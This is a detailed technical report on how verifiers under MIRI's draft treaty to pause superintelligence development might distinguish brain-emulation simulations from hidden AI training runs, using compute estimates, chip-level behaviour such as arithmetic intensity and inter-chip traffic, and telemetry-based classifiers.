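# Telling brain simulation from AI training on monitored chips

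## The rules at issue and the two kinds of computation

Brain simulation and artificial intelligence (AI) training can run on the same computer chips. A brain simulation calculates how a network of model nerve cells changes over time. AI training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a program until the program does some task well. Some proposals for slowing AI development would cap training and have an outside party, the verifier, check what the operator (whoever owns or runs a large group of chips) is computing on them. If the rules cap training but allow brain simulation, the verifier must tell the two apart, and the operator may try to pass one off as the other.

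No such regime is in force. A detailed draft of one does exist, and most of the difficulty is already visible in its definitions.

### Spiking simulations and brain emulations

A neuron collects electrical input from other neurons. When that input raises its voltage enough, the neuron sends out a brief pulse called a spike, which reaches the next neuron through a junction called a synapse. Some synapses make the receiving neuron more likely to spike, either strongly or weakly, and others make it less likely to spike.

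The simplest model in wide use, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, keeps one changing number per cell, the voltage $V$ across its membrane:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

The input current $I$, multiplied by the membrane's resistance $R$, drives the voltage up. The other term pulls the voltage back towards its resting value at a rate set by $\tau$. When $V$ crosses a threshold, the program records a spike, resets $V$, and adds a small current to each downstream neuron, scaled by the strength of the connecting synapse. A program that does this for a whole network is a spiking simulation. It typically updates every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, so one simulated second takes 10,000 rounds of updates.

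Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that this model takes 4 to 40 FLOP per neuron per simulated millisecond. (A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication; FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.) The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which also tracks the channels that let sodium and potassium through the membrane, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Dividing each neuron into compartments to represent its branches requires still more.

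The same survey defines a simulation as matching a system's outputs by whatever means, and an emulation as matching them by reproducing the system's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biological detail. The survey's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which can imitate the writer's style but will most likely make up a plausible answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

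"Spiking simulation" means any simulation of spikes and synapses over time steps, whether or not the wiring came from a real animal. A chip does the same kind of arithmetic for a network with invented wiring as for one copied from a fly. A rule that allowed emulations but no other spiking simulations would therefore have to rely on records of where the model came from.

Neuroscientists disagree on whether an emulation has to learn. The survey's companion website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), sets a minimum that includes nearly all the neurons, accurate wiring and the timescale of spikes, but does not mention learning. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) sets a stricter standard for calling an emulation biologically faithful, which includes the full growth and pruning of connections, and acknowledges that no existing model meets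 it. The stricter standard makes verification harder, because a simulation whose synapses change as it runs starts to resemble training.

### Gradient-based training and inference

AI developers also call their models neural networks, but these models only loosely resemble brain tissue. A standard language model consists of layers of simple arithmetic units and does not simulate spikes or the passage of time. The units are joined by weights, numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights.

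Training starts from random weights. In the forward pass, the program runs a batch of examples through the network and measures how far its predictions miss, which gives an error $L$. In the backward pass it works out how a small change in each weight would alter that error. An optimizer then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In the simplest version the update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla_w L$$

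where $\eta$ is the step size. The cycle repeats a great many times. Inference is what happens afterwards, when somebody runs the finished model to get answers and the weights stay put.

A spiking simulation with fixed synapses is more like inference than training, because its parameters stay the same while its voltages change. But someone must first choose those parameters. Zanichelli and colleagues describe newer simulators that fit a neuron model to recordings by gradient descent, the same family of methods used to train AI systems. One brain-modelling project can therefore include both kinds of computation, minutes or months apart.

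### The draft agreement

In November 2025 the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with extinction risk from AI, published an example treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt, potentially for decades, progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. They write that the political will for this does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes how countries might reach such an agreement in stages, beginning with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyber attacks on critical infrastructure.

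The draft limits training runs by the total FLOP they consume. It bans any new run above $10^{24}$. For a run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, the operator must report it beforehand, open the code and data to inspection, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Runs below $10^{22}$ need no permission. Further training of models that predate the agreement has a lower ceiling of $10^{23}$. These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues put the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, at $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, three times the limit for new runs.

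Training runs in the middle band may use only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the treaty's inspectorate, a Coalition Technical Body, would maintain. The list is meant to keep new algorithms out, and an unfamiliar method in the training code would count as evidence of forbidden research.

The rules also require any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to sit in a declared, monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that performs up to 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. The same requirement applies to any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes (GB) of memory on its chips, the total for 16 H100s. Assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, as the drafters do, an unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to reach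 the monitored band at $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach the banned band at $10^{24}$.

### What an emulation needs

Brain modellers and AI developers want the same chips. A time-stepped simulation applies the same few equations to millions or billions of cells at once, which suits graphics processing units (GPUs) such as the H100. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the field as moving from specialised supercomputers built on ordinary processors towards GPUs. The table compares their estimates for real-time emulation with the draft's hardware limit. The fly's figures are Schons's ranges for a single neuron and its synapses (1 to 10 million FLOP/s and 1 to 100 kilobytes) multiplied by 140,000 neurons.

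| Brain | Neurons | Arithmetic | Memory | Against the 16-H100 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | about 0.1–1.4 trillion FLOP/s | 0.1–14 GB | far below |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.1, or 5–10, quadrillion FLOP/s | 1,000–2,000 GB | below on arithmetic, on the line for memory |
| Human | 86 billion | 10 quintillion FLOP/s | 1–3 million GB | about 600 to 2,300 times above |

A fly emulation fits on one GPU, and Schons thinks a modern laptop would be enough. Both figures for the mouse come from the survey team, the lower from a figure caption in the full survey and the higher from the website. They differ by a factor of 50 to 100, which gives a fair idea of how uncertain these numbers are, but both are under the arithmetic limit of roughly 16 quadrillion FLOP/s. Whether a mouse emulation could run unmonitored in a university building therefore depends on how much memory it needs.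 One at the low end of the range could, but one at the high end could not.

The human estimate is even less certain. A 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which the survey takes as its starting point, gave a range of $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ FLOP/s, depending on how much biological detail turns out to matter. The newer estimates also leave out long-term changes in the synapses, so they apply to emulations that could not form new memories.

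A team at Fudan University in China has already simulated a human-scale network of 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Brain scans guided the wiring only coarsely, since nobody has a synapse-level map of a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies experimental data, not hardware, as the main barrier to better models. It suggests that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade and puts a human project "in about a decade or more". For some years, genuine brain simulations on monitored clusters would probably be mouse-scale work or feasibility runs like Fudan's, rather than emulations of people.

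### How the draft would treat a brain simulation

Under the draft's wording, the monitoring rules cover a large brain simulation, the training caps mostly do not, and it is unclear whether the research limits do.

Monitoring is the clearest of these. The draft defines a covered cluster by what its chips could do, regardless of how they are used, and its examples include "every supercomputer". A neuroscience institute with three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would have to declare them even if it had never trained a model. Scher and colleagues write that monitoring would limit data centres to "non-AI activities or permitted AI activities like running old models".

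The training caps depend on two definitions. A training run is a process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", by gradients or by "other search/learning methods". AI means a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action in the physical, social or digital world. An emulated mouse that steers a virtual body through a maze plausibly fits the definition of AI, but a simulated slab of cortex with no body and no task does not obviously fit. The drafters concede that this definition may be too broad, but they kept it broad so that nobody could escape the treaty by inventing a kind of AI that was not machine learning.

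Suppose the emulation is an AI. If its synapses are fixed, the computation optimizes nothing and the caps do not apply, however many operations it uses. The classification matters because a human emulation running at 10 quintillion FLOP/s would pass $10^{22}$ FLOP in 17 minutes and $10^{24}$ in about 28 hours, so inspectors who classified it as training would have to stop it on its second day. Fitting an emulation's parameters by gradient descent looks like training on any reading of the rules. Above $10^{22}$ FLOP, it would need the inspectors' approval, and its methods would have to be on the approved list. If synapses change by a biological rule during the run, it is unclear whether "other search/learning methods" covers them.

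The article on chip use lets inspectors rely on cameras, power and network measurements, functions built into the chips, and re-runs of declared work. If the Technical Body judges that these cannot give enough assurance that no prohibited activity is under way, the operator must switch the hardware off. The operator would therefore have to shut down even a brain simulation that the draft permits if nobody could show that it was one.

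The same article allows limits on how chips run. One such limit, slow cables between chips, is meant to prevent AI training but would also hold back multi-chip brain emulations. Scher and colleagues note that training needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so slow cables would block training and permit inference. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory capacity and the links between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for mammal-sized simulations.

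The draft's research rules leave scientific applications unrestricted unless they advance general abilities towards artificial superintelligence (ASI). Its commentary also keeps open the option of restricting other routes to AI, such as connectomics (the mapping of neural wiring) and brain-inspired AI, "if research in those paradigms seems likely to lead to ASI". The worry is that another paradigm might need so much less computing power that counting chips would no longer help. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body could change the research boundary immediately for thirty days. The Body may also authorise exceptions for activities it deems safe, even above $10^{24}$ FLOP. The draft gives self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples and does not mention brain emulation.

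### Emulation as a use for the pause

Some people who want AI development to slow down also have a reason to want emulation to continue. A pause would give researchers time to learn how to make advanced AI follow human intentions, but Scher and colleagues doubt that AI systems can be trusted to do that research. An emulated human researcher might be more trustworthy and, as a program, could be copied many times. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, aims to assess whether such hopes are realistic, including the hope of scaling up trusted human cognition during a critical period. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a related motive, which is that AI built on the brain's architecture might be easier to align with human values.

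The argument's weak point is timing. Even on an optimistic view, human emulation is a decade or more away, so a short pause would end before emulation could help. A pause of several decades, which is what MIRI's team has in mind, might last long enough. A dishonest operator could also use the argument as a respectable cover story.

### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier facing a job declared as a brain simulation can stop a real simulation or pass a hidden training run.

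Stopping a real simulation sets back research. The survey expresses the hope that brain models will speed up the testing of treatments for neurological and psychiatric illness. It also estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so wrongly halting a handful of clusters could delay much of the field's work. Wrongful halts also weaken the bargain behind the treaty, since Scher and colleagues count on continued use of AI chips as a reason for states to join. Most of this damage is recoverable. An operator who has saved the state of the network can resume the run once the verifier clears it, though a careful check of a confidential model may take a long time.

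Letting hidden training through could be far worse, if the drafters are right about superintelligence. In their view a breakout by anyone "cannot be allowed to happen even once". Readers who think that risk is remote will weigh the errors differently, but even on the drafters' premises the potential harm depends on the size of the cluster. A mouse emulation needs the memory of 13 to 25 H100s. At half of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, those chips would take between two and a half and five years to complete a banned $10^{24}$-FLOP training run, although in under three weeks they could finish a $10^{22}$-FLOP run that should have had inspectors present. A human emulation needs the memory of 12,500 to 37,500 H100s, which could complete the banned run in 15 to 45 hours.

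A stricter test misses less AI training but wrongly flags more brain simulation, and how strict it should be depends on the size of the cluster. A day of undetected training on a mouse-scale cluster achieves little and can still be caught later, but a human-scale cluster could finish an entire prohibited training run between weekly checks.

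## What a spiking simulation and a training run each do to a chip

A spiking simulation spends most of its time moving small pieces of data to and from scattered places in memory, while a training run spends most of it multiplying large matrices. Most of the other differences a verifier might be able to measure follow from this one, and they are easiest to see by following each computation through a single step.

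### One step of a simulation

Neuroscientists compare simulators on a standard test case, a 2014 model by Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann of the circuitry beneath one square millimetre of cortical surface. This cortical microcircuit model has 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 300 million synapses, or roughly 3,880 per neuron. The neurons fire an average of 3.2 times a second, and simulators advance the model in steps of 0.1 milliseconds.

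*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) divides each simulation step into four phases: update, collocate, communicate and deliver. The names come from NEST, a widely used simulator.

In the update phase the program advances every neuron. Over a step of fixed length the leaky integrate-and-fire equation has an exact solution, so the program can work out the decay factors once, at the start, and afterwards only has to multiply and add:

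$$V_{t+1} = a V_t + b I_t + c, \qquad I_{t+1} = d\,I_t + \text{incoming spikes}$$

$V$ and $I$ are again the voltage and the input current, and $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are constants. The program then records which neurons have fired, on average 25 of the 77,169 per step. The collocate phase packs their ID numbers into a short list, and in the communicate phase the processors exchange these lists.

Delivering the spikes takes most of the time. For each neuron on the list, the program looks up its roughly 3,880 outgoing synapses. In Schöfmann and colleagues' implementation, each synapse takes seven bytes: four for its strength, one for its delay and two for the target neuron's identity. The program adds the strength to the slot in the target's input buffer that makes the current arrive after the right delay. Twenty-five spikes require about 96,000 of these additions. Their addresses depend on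 which neurons fired, so the chip can rarely fetch the data in advance.

Although updating the neurons takes several times more arithmetic than delivering the spikes, Schöfmann and colleagues found that updating took the least time of the four phases and delivery the most.

The shortest synaptic delay in the microcircuit is one step. A spike fired in one step can therefore affect another neuron in the next, so the processors have to exchange spikes at every step, or 10,000 times per biological second (one second of simulated time). The program has to compute the steps in order, even with more hardware.

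### One step of training

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer of the forward pass, the chip multiplies a matrix of current values for a batch of tokens by a matrix of weights. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The size and location of nearly every matrix are known before the run begins.

The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because each layer does two multiplications of the same size instead of one. One calculates how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the previous layer needs for its own backward step. The other calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights. The backward pass therefore takes 4 FLOP per weight per token, and the two passes together take 6.

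In a large run, many chips each process a share of the batch and compute their own estimate of the gradient. The chips exchange and average these estimates, and the optimizer then adjusts every weight. The usual optimizers also keep one or two running averages for each weight, but they need only about a dozen operations per weight per batch.

For a model with 7 billion weights and a batch of 4 million tokens, the forward and backward passes take $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, or 24 million operations per weight. The optimizer's dozen operations per weight are negligible by comparison. On 256 H100s at half of peak speed, the passes take about 1.3 seconds. If every chip holds a full set of gradients in 16-bit numbers, each must combine 14 gigabytes of gradients with those on the other chips.

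### Counting the operations

The arithmetic in one biological second of simulation has a part that depends on the number of neurons and a part that depends on how often they fire:

$$F_{\text{sim}} = N \times s \times k_u \;+\; S \times r \times k_e$$

$N$ is the number of neurons, $s$ the number of steps per biological second, and $k_u$ the number of operations in one neuron update. $S$ is the number of synapses, $r$ the mean firing rate, and $k_e$ the number of operations in one synaptic event, which is the arrival of one spike at one synapse.

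For training, the total depends on the number of parameters (mostly weights), $P$, and the number of tokens, $D$:

$$F_{\text{train}} \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, close to the $3 \times 10^{24}$ that MIRI's team quotes.

For the microcircuit, $k_u$ and $k_e$ are the only soft numbers. The update equations above contain three multiplications and three additions, and the threshold test and background input bring the count to about 10. A synaptic event needs one addition, or two if the program has to merge partial sums afterwards. So:

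- neuron updates: $77{,}169 \times 10{,}000 \times 10 \approx 7.7 \times 10^9$ FLOP
- synaptic events: $3 \times 10^8 \times 3.2 \times 2 \approx 1.9 \times 10^9$ FLOP

The total is about $10^{10}$ FLOP per biological second, so a microcircuit running in real time needs roughly a hundred-thousandth of an H100's peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s.

Published counts support the estimate. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), a review of work on this benchmark, gives 9.6 billion synaptic events per ten biological seconds, which matches the 0.96 billion per second used here. *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models* (Cremonesi and Schürmann, 2020) reports a hand count of 230,000 FLOP per neuron per biological second for a similar network, which would be $1.8 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP per biological second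 for the microcircuit. Zanichelli and colleagues' range for this neuron model implies only 0.3 to 3 billion, but even the top of that range allows just 4 operations per step, fewer than the equations need. The estimate of $10^{10}$ is probably right to within a factor of two or three.

At this rate, the microcircuit simulation would have to cover about 32,000 years of biological time to use $10^{22}$ FLOP, the level that triggers inspection under the draft treaty. Training the 7-billion-weight model on its 256 chips would use that much in 22 hours.

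### Arithmetic intensity

A chip can only calculate with data that has reached it, so its speed depends on a program's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. The H100's memory delivers about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. Dividing the chip's peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s by that figure gives a balance point of about 295 FLOP per byte. When arithmetic intensity is below this point, memory bandwidth limits the program's speed, and the tensor cores, which multiply dense matrices, are partly idle.

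A synaptic event falls far below the balance point. To perform one addition, the program reads seven bytes of synapse data, then reads and rewrites a four-byte slot in the target's buffer. That is 1 FLOP for 15 bytes, or 0.07 FLOP per byte, more than 4,000 times too low to keep the chip busy. The real figure can be even lower, because memory delivers data in fixed-size blocks. Cremonesi and Schürmann assume that each scattered access on an ordinary processor loads a full 64-byte block, most of which is unused.

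Using the tensor cores' peak in the comparison makes little difference. The H100's ordinary 32-bit units perform about 67 trillion FLOP/s, so their balance point is 20 FLOP per byte, still hundreds of times the ratio for a synaptic event.

Matrix multiplication, by contrast, has high intensity because it uses every number many times. Multiplying two square matrices with $n$ rows takes $2n^3$ operations, but in 16-bit numbers the program needs to move only $6n^2$ bytes, two for each entry of the two inputs and the result, so the intensity is $n/3$. For matrices with 4,096 rows, a typical size in language models, that is about 1,365 FLOP per byte, well above the balance point.

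Cremonesi and Schürmann calculated the arithmetic intensity of three complete brain models. The simple point-neuron network had 0.23 FLOP per byte, a version with more realistic synapses had 0.13, and a reconstruction of rat cortex with fully branched neurons had 0.27. Their analysis leaves out long-term learning. It covers processors of the late 2010s, but the ratio depends mostly on the models' equations, so it should be similar on newer chips.

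*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) allows a rough test. It simulated 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer built from ordinary processors. The program sustained 24.44 quadrillion FLOP/s, or 1.1% of those nodes' combined peak. LineShine's nodes have a balance point of about 15 FLOP per byte, so at an intensity of 0.2 the predicted share is 1.3%. The match may be partly luck, since only some of each node's data fits in its fastest memory. On an H100, the predicted share at the same intensity would be less than 0.1%.

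Even with one percent of a supercomputer's capacity, CerebroSim would pass $10^{22}$ FLOP in under five days, so a verifier who only counted operations would soon have to treat it as a training run.

### Traffic, rhythm and number format

The table sets out how the two computations usually differ on a chip.

| | Spiking simulation | Gradient-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic intensity | about 0.1 to 0.3 FLOP per byte | hundreds or more in the main matrix multiplications |
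| Tensor cores | usually idle | busy for most of each step |
| Number format | usually 32-bit or 64-bit | mostly 16-bit, sometimes 8-bit |
| Memory access | scattered, depends on which neurons fired | long regular blocks, known in advance |
| Traffic between chips | many short lists of spikes | gigabytes of gradients per step |
| Length of a step | tens of microseconds to milliseconds | often a second or more |

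The traffic differs in kind as well as amount. Messages between processes in CerebroSim average 357 bytes. Feng and colleagues point out that network links approach full speed only with packets of several kilobytes, so sending such messages one by one would use about 4.4% of a link's capacity. Cremonesi and Schürmann's model predicts that as a cluster grows, the main bottleneck for simulations always becomes latency, the time a message takes to arrive, and never link capacity.

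Adding chips can therefore make a simulation slower. Schöfmann and colleagues ran the microcircuit at 22.7 times real time on four Graphcore IPUs, which are AI chips with memory beside each core. On eight, their best speed was 15.6 times real time.

This also matters for the draft treaty's proposal to allow only slow cables between chips. Limiting capacity alone might hurt spiking simulations less than training, but adding delay to every message would hurt them badly. Spike traffic can still be substantial, because some simulators send every spike to every chip. If 230 million neurons fire eight times a second, and each spike takes four bytes to identify its neuron, every chip receives about 7 gigabytes per biological second.

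A training step lasts thousands of times longer than a simulation step. On a single fast graphics card, a microcircuit simulation step takes about 27 microseconds, so a power meter that takes ten readings a second would average about 3,700 steps into each reading and show a nearly steady load. That load would rise when the network fires more, because more spikes have to be delivered. A training step is long enough for the same meter to show the chip alternating between calculation and gradient exchange, unless the operator overlaps the two.

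Number format is the weakest of these differences because it is largely a matter of habit. NEST uses 64-bit numbers, and Schöfmann and colleagues use 32-bit ones. They also stored the synapse strengths in 16 bits, which preserved the network's statistics but did not speed up the simulation on their chips. *SPARK* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) presents Spark, a GPU simulator that uses 16-bit numbers by default. For three neuron models, including Hodgkin–Huxley, its spike times stayed close to those of Brian2, an established simulator, running at 32 bits. Spark also runs on JAX, a software library that AI developers use for training, so neither its number format nor its library would identify it as a brain simulation.

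### How fast simulators run

Researchers usually report a simulation's speed as a multiple of real time and its energy use as energy per synaptic event. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful recent measurements on clusters of AI chips, made with NEST GPU, the graphics-processor version of NEST.

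| Model | Hardware | Speed | Energy per event | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcircuit, 77,169 neurons | one RTX 4090 (2023) | 3.7 times faster than real time | 74 nanojoules | Senk and colleagues |
| Microcircuit | four Graphcore IPUs (2026) | 22.7 times faster | 13 nanojoules | Schöfmann and colleagues |
| Macaque visual cortex, 4.1 million neurons | 32 V100 GPUs (2025) | about 15 times slower | not given | Golosio and colleagues |
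| Human-scale network, 86 billion neurons | 14,012 GPUs (2024) | 65 to 119 times slower | not given | the Fudan University team |

The best GPU result that Schöfmann and colleagues could list in 2026 was still one from 2023, set on an RTX 4090 gaming card with GeNN, a simulator designed for GPUs. An H100 has more than three times the card's memory bandwidth, but that might not help much. If bandwidth were the only limit, an H100 could run the microcircuit about 50 times faster than real time, even with a full 64-byte transfer for every synaptic event. GPU programs fall far short of that because, as Senk and colleagues explain, a GPU runs its work in separately launched batches of instructions. Each launch takes at least 2.5 microseconds and GeNN needs four per step, so launching alone takes at least 10 microseconds for every 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time. That caps the speed at ten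 times real time.

A chip can draw substantial power while barely using its arithmetic units. The energy figure for the RTX 4090 implies an average draw of about 260 watts, more than half the card's rated 450, while the card did less than a thousandth of the arithmetic it could have done. Schöfmann and colleagues warn that published energy figures cover different parts of the machine in different studies, so the 260 watts is approximate.

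Communication between GPUs limited the speed of the macaque simulation. Golosio and colleagues gave each of 32 cortical areas its own GPU, and simulating one second of biological time took about 15 seconds. When they moved the model to newer A100s with much faster links inside each server, the speed hardly changed, because the slower connections between servers still limited it.

The same team ran a simpler random network on up to 1,024 A100s, with 230.4 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses. The "thousands of GPUs" in the paper's title refers to estimates. The computing centre did not allow larger runs, so the team had four processes each build their share of a much bigger network without simulating any activity. This test showed that the network would fit in memory on up to 16,384 GPUs, but did not measure its speed. The team expects JUPITER, a European supercomputer, to hold 20 billion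 neurons and 100 trillion synapses.

The Fudan simulation is far larger but, as Golosio and colleagues note, it does not store information about individual synapses. If the wiring is random and fixed, a simulator can instead regenerate the same synapses from the same random seed each time a neuron fires. An emulation copied from a real brain can't do this, because its wiring is data that the program has to store and read.

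Franco and Gershenson report that Spark runs 5 to 350 times faster than Brian2's compiled version. Their tests used small networks built from pools of 1,024 neurons, and Brian2 ran on an ordinary processor, so these figures cannot go in the table with the others.

### Where the contrast weakens

More realistic neuron models require more arithmetic. Cremonesi and Schürmann count 8.5 billion FLOP per biological second for one fully branched neuron, nearly 40,000 times as many as for a point neuron. Scaled up to 86 billion neurons, their figures imply $2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP per biological second for a human brain of point neurons and $7 \times 10^{20}$ for one of branched neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate for a human emulation, $10^{19}$, lies between the two.

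The extra work still looks different from training. At every step the program solves a small system of equations for each neuron and evaluates exponentials for its ion channels, and neither task suits tensor cores. Arithmetic intensity also hardly rises as long as the data comes from main memory. If one neuron's data fits in the chip's cache and the program advances that neuron several steps before moving to the next, the arithmetic units get much busier. A simulation of a mouse cortex with 9 million such neurons still reached only an estimated 7.31 quadrillion FLOP/s on 145,728 nodes of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, or about 1.5% of the nodes' nominal peak.

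A programmer can also deliberately turn a simulation into matrix multiplication. The program stores a grid with one entry for every pair of neurons, most of them zero, instead of a list of synapses. At each step, it multiplies the grid by a column of ones and zeros that marks which neurons fired. Ignoring delays, the microcircuit's grid has 6 billion entries and takes up 12 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, which fits easily on an H100. Each step takes 12 billion operations, but only about one entry in 62,000 affects the result. The method is impractical for a single network because reading the grid takes 3.6 milliseconds, which makes the simulation run 36 times slower than real time, at an intensity of about 1 FLOP per byte.

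This changes when a researcher runs many copies at once, say 300 runs of the same circuit with different inputs. The chip can read the grid once and apply it to all 300, which raises the intensity to about 300 FLOP per byte, at the balance point. The tensor cores would then be as busy as in training. At peak speed the chip would simulate about eight biological seconds per second, summed over the copies, which is better than the best GPU result in the table. A sparse program that ran its copies side by side should be faster still, since it would skip nearly all the multiplications by zero. But the dense version is simple to write and a researcher might plausibly choose it, so a verifier could not treat busy tensor cores in a declared simulation as proof of fraud. The simulation would still differ from training in that the grid never changes, there is no backward pass, and the chips have no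 gradients to exchange.

CerebroSim also uses matrix hardware, but to save memory. Feng and Lyu's team wrote a random-number generator that regenerates synapses when the program needs them, and it runs on the matrix units of LineShine's processors. In a test on part of the brain model, this technique and a more compact index together cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. The generator works in small integers, whereas training mostly uses floating-point numbers. A counter that separates the two would therefore help tell the simulation from training, but one that records only whether the matrix units are active would not.

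Better engineering is also reducing the differences in traffic. CerebroSim bundles short messages into larger packets. Most of its spikes are not due for dozens of steps, so the program can send them while it is still calculating. *OACM* (Feng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets each process run ahead for several steps before all of them synchronise. If a spike arrives late, the program rolls back the affected neurons and recomputes them. On a marmoset brain model spread over as many as 174 nodes, this ran up to 1.4 times faster than the simulator it was based on. A verifier who expects tiny messages after every step could therefore miss the more efficient simulators.

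Inference can also be limited by memory, so it can be confused with a brain simulation. To write one token for one user, a language model reads each two-byte weight and uses it for one multiplication and one addition, an intensity of about 1 FLOP per byte. With weight matrices of 4,096 rows, an operator has to process about 345 tokens at once to reach the H100's balance point. Low intensity is therefore evidence against efficient training, but it does not show that the chip is simulating a brain. The order of the reads separates inference from a simulation, because a language model reads its weights in long, regular blocks. Some training also includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, and the training program then adjusts the model's weights according to how well the answers scored. A verifier who looked only at the writing stage would miss the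 training.

On a large cluster, training matters even if it uses only a small fraction of the chips' peak speed. Suppose 12,500 H100s, the fewest that could hold a human emulation, ran a genuine simulation and had enough spare memory to also train at 1% of their peak speed. The average load on the tensor cores would look negligible, but the hidden run would reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in 22 hours and $10^{24}$ in about three months. A simulation limited by memory would probably use less than 0.1% of peak, with little or none of that on the tensor cores. The training would therefore account for most of the cluster's arithmetic, and a counter precise enough to register 1% should detect it.

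## Classifying jobs from the chip's own counters

Nvidia's chips report readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use, and data centres already collect this telemetry to keep their machines working. A telemetry classifier is a program that uses a short stretch of these readings to estimate the probability that the chip is training an AI model. One such classifier, published in June 2026, was right about 98% of the time. But its developers name no brain simulation among their test programs, and the classifier doesn't use readings of tensor-core activity, which is probably the clearest difference between a simulation and training.

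### Where the idea came from

Computing centres began classifying jobs in order to run their machines more efficiently. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released recordings of 3,430 labelled jobs from an MIT cluster and invited other researchers to identify each job's program. Each sample held about 60 seconds of readings from seven GPU sensors. The team's best method identified the correct one of 26 neural-network designs in 93% of samples from the middle of a job. Its accuracy was only 82% on samples from the first minute, perhaps because programs spend that minute loading data, which looks much the same whatever the network.

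*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed using such data for regulation. Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which could check what the chips are doing. Under the proposal, a cloud company would list the hardware set-ups on which a customer could efficiently train one of the most advanced models, record telemetry from known jobs on each, and build a classifier from the recordings. A customer who wanted such a set-up would have to prove their identity and declare the job. The company would then compare the declaration with the classifier's output and investigate doubtful cases.

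Heim and colleagues thought that scientific computing could probably be distinguished from AI, partly because it tends to use more precise number formats. They were more cautious about the accuracy figures then available, because researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and real data centres would be messier. They warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a false alarm means reporting a customer to a regulator.

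### From readings to a probability

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier for this kind of enforcement and then tried to defeat it. Rahman works at MIRI, and enforcing MIRI's draft treaty would require a similar classifier.

The classifier reads nine counters once a second. Two measure the share of time that the processor and the memory are busy. The others are memory in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the data sent and received over PCIe, the connection between a GPU and the rest of its computer. Reading these counters does not slow the job down or expose the model's weights or data. More detailed profiling can slow a job down greatly, and Rahman and Tajdari cite one method that adds 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time.

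The program cuts the readings into overlapping windows. In the main tests each window lasted 30 seconds and a new one began every 15 seconds, so a window held 270 numbers. From these the program calculates 166 features, which summarise the window's level, variation and rhythm. Each counter has 13 basic statistics, including its mean, its maximum and its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Another 15 features measure autocorrelation, which is how closely a signal $x$ matches a copy of itself shifted by $k$ seconds:

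$$r_k = \frac{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})(x_{t+k} - \bar{x})}{\sum_t (x_t - \bar{x})^2}$$

Suppose a chip alternates between five seconds at 600 watts and five seconds at 400. Its mean power is 500 watts and its coefficient of variation is 0.2. Shifting the signal by five seconds aligns the highs with the lows, so $r_5$ is strongly negative, while shifting it by ten seconds aligns highs with highs and makes $r_{10}$ strongly positive. A chip with a steady load has a coefficient of variation near zero and no such pattern. The remaining features include how fast memory use grows, how soon it levels off and how much of the time the chip is idle.

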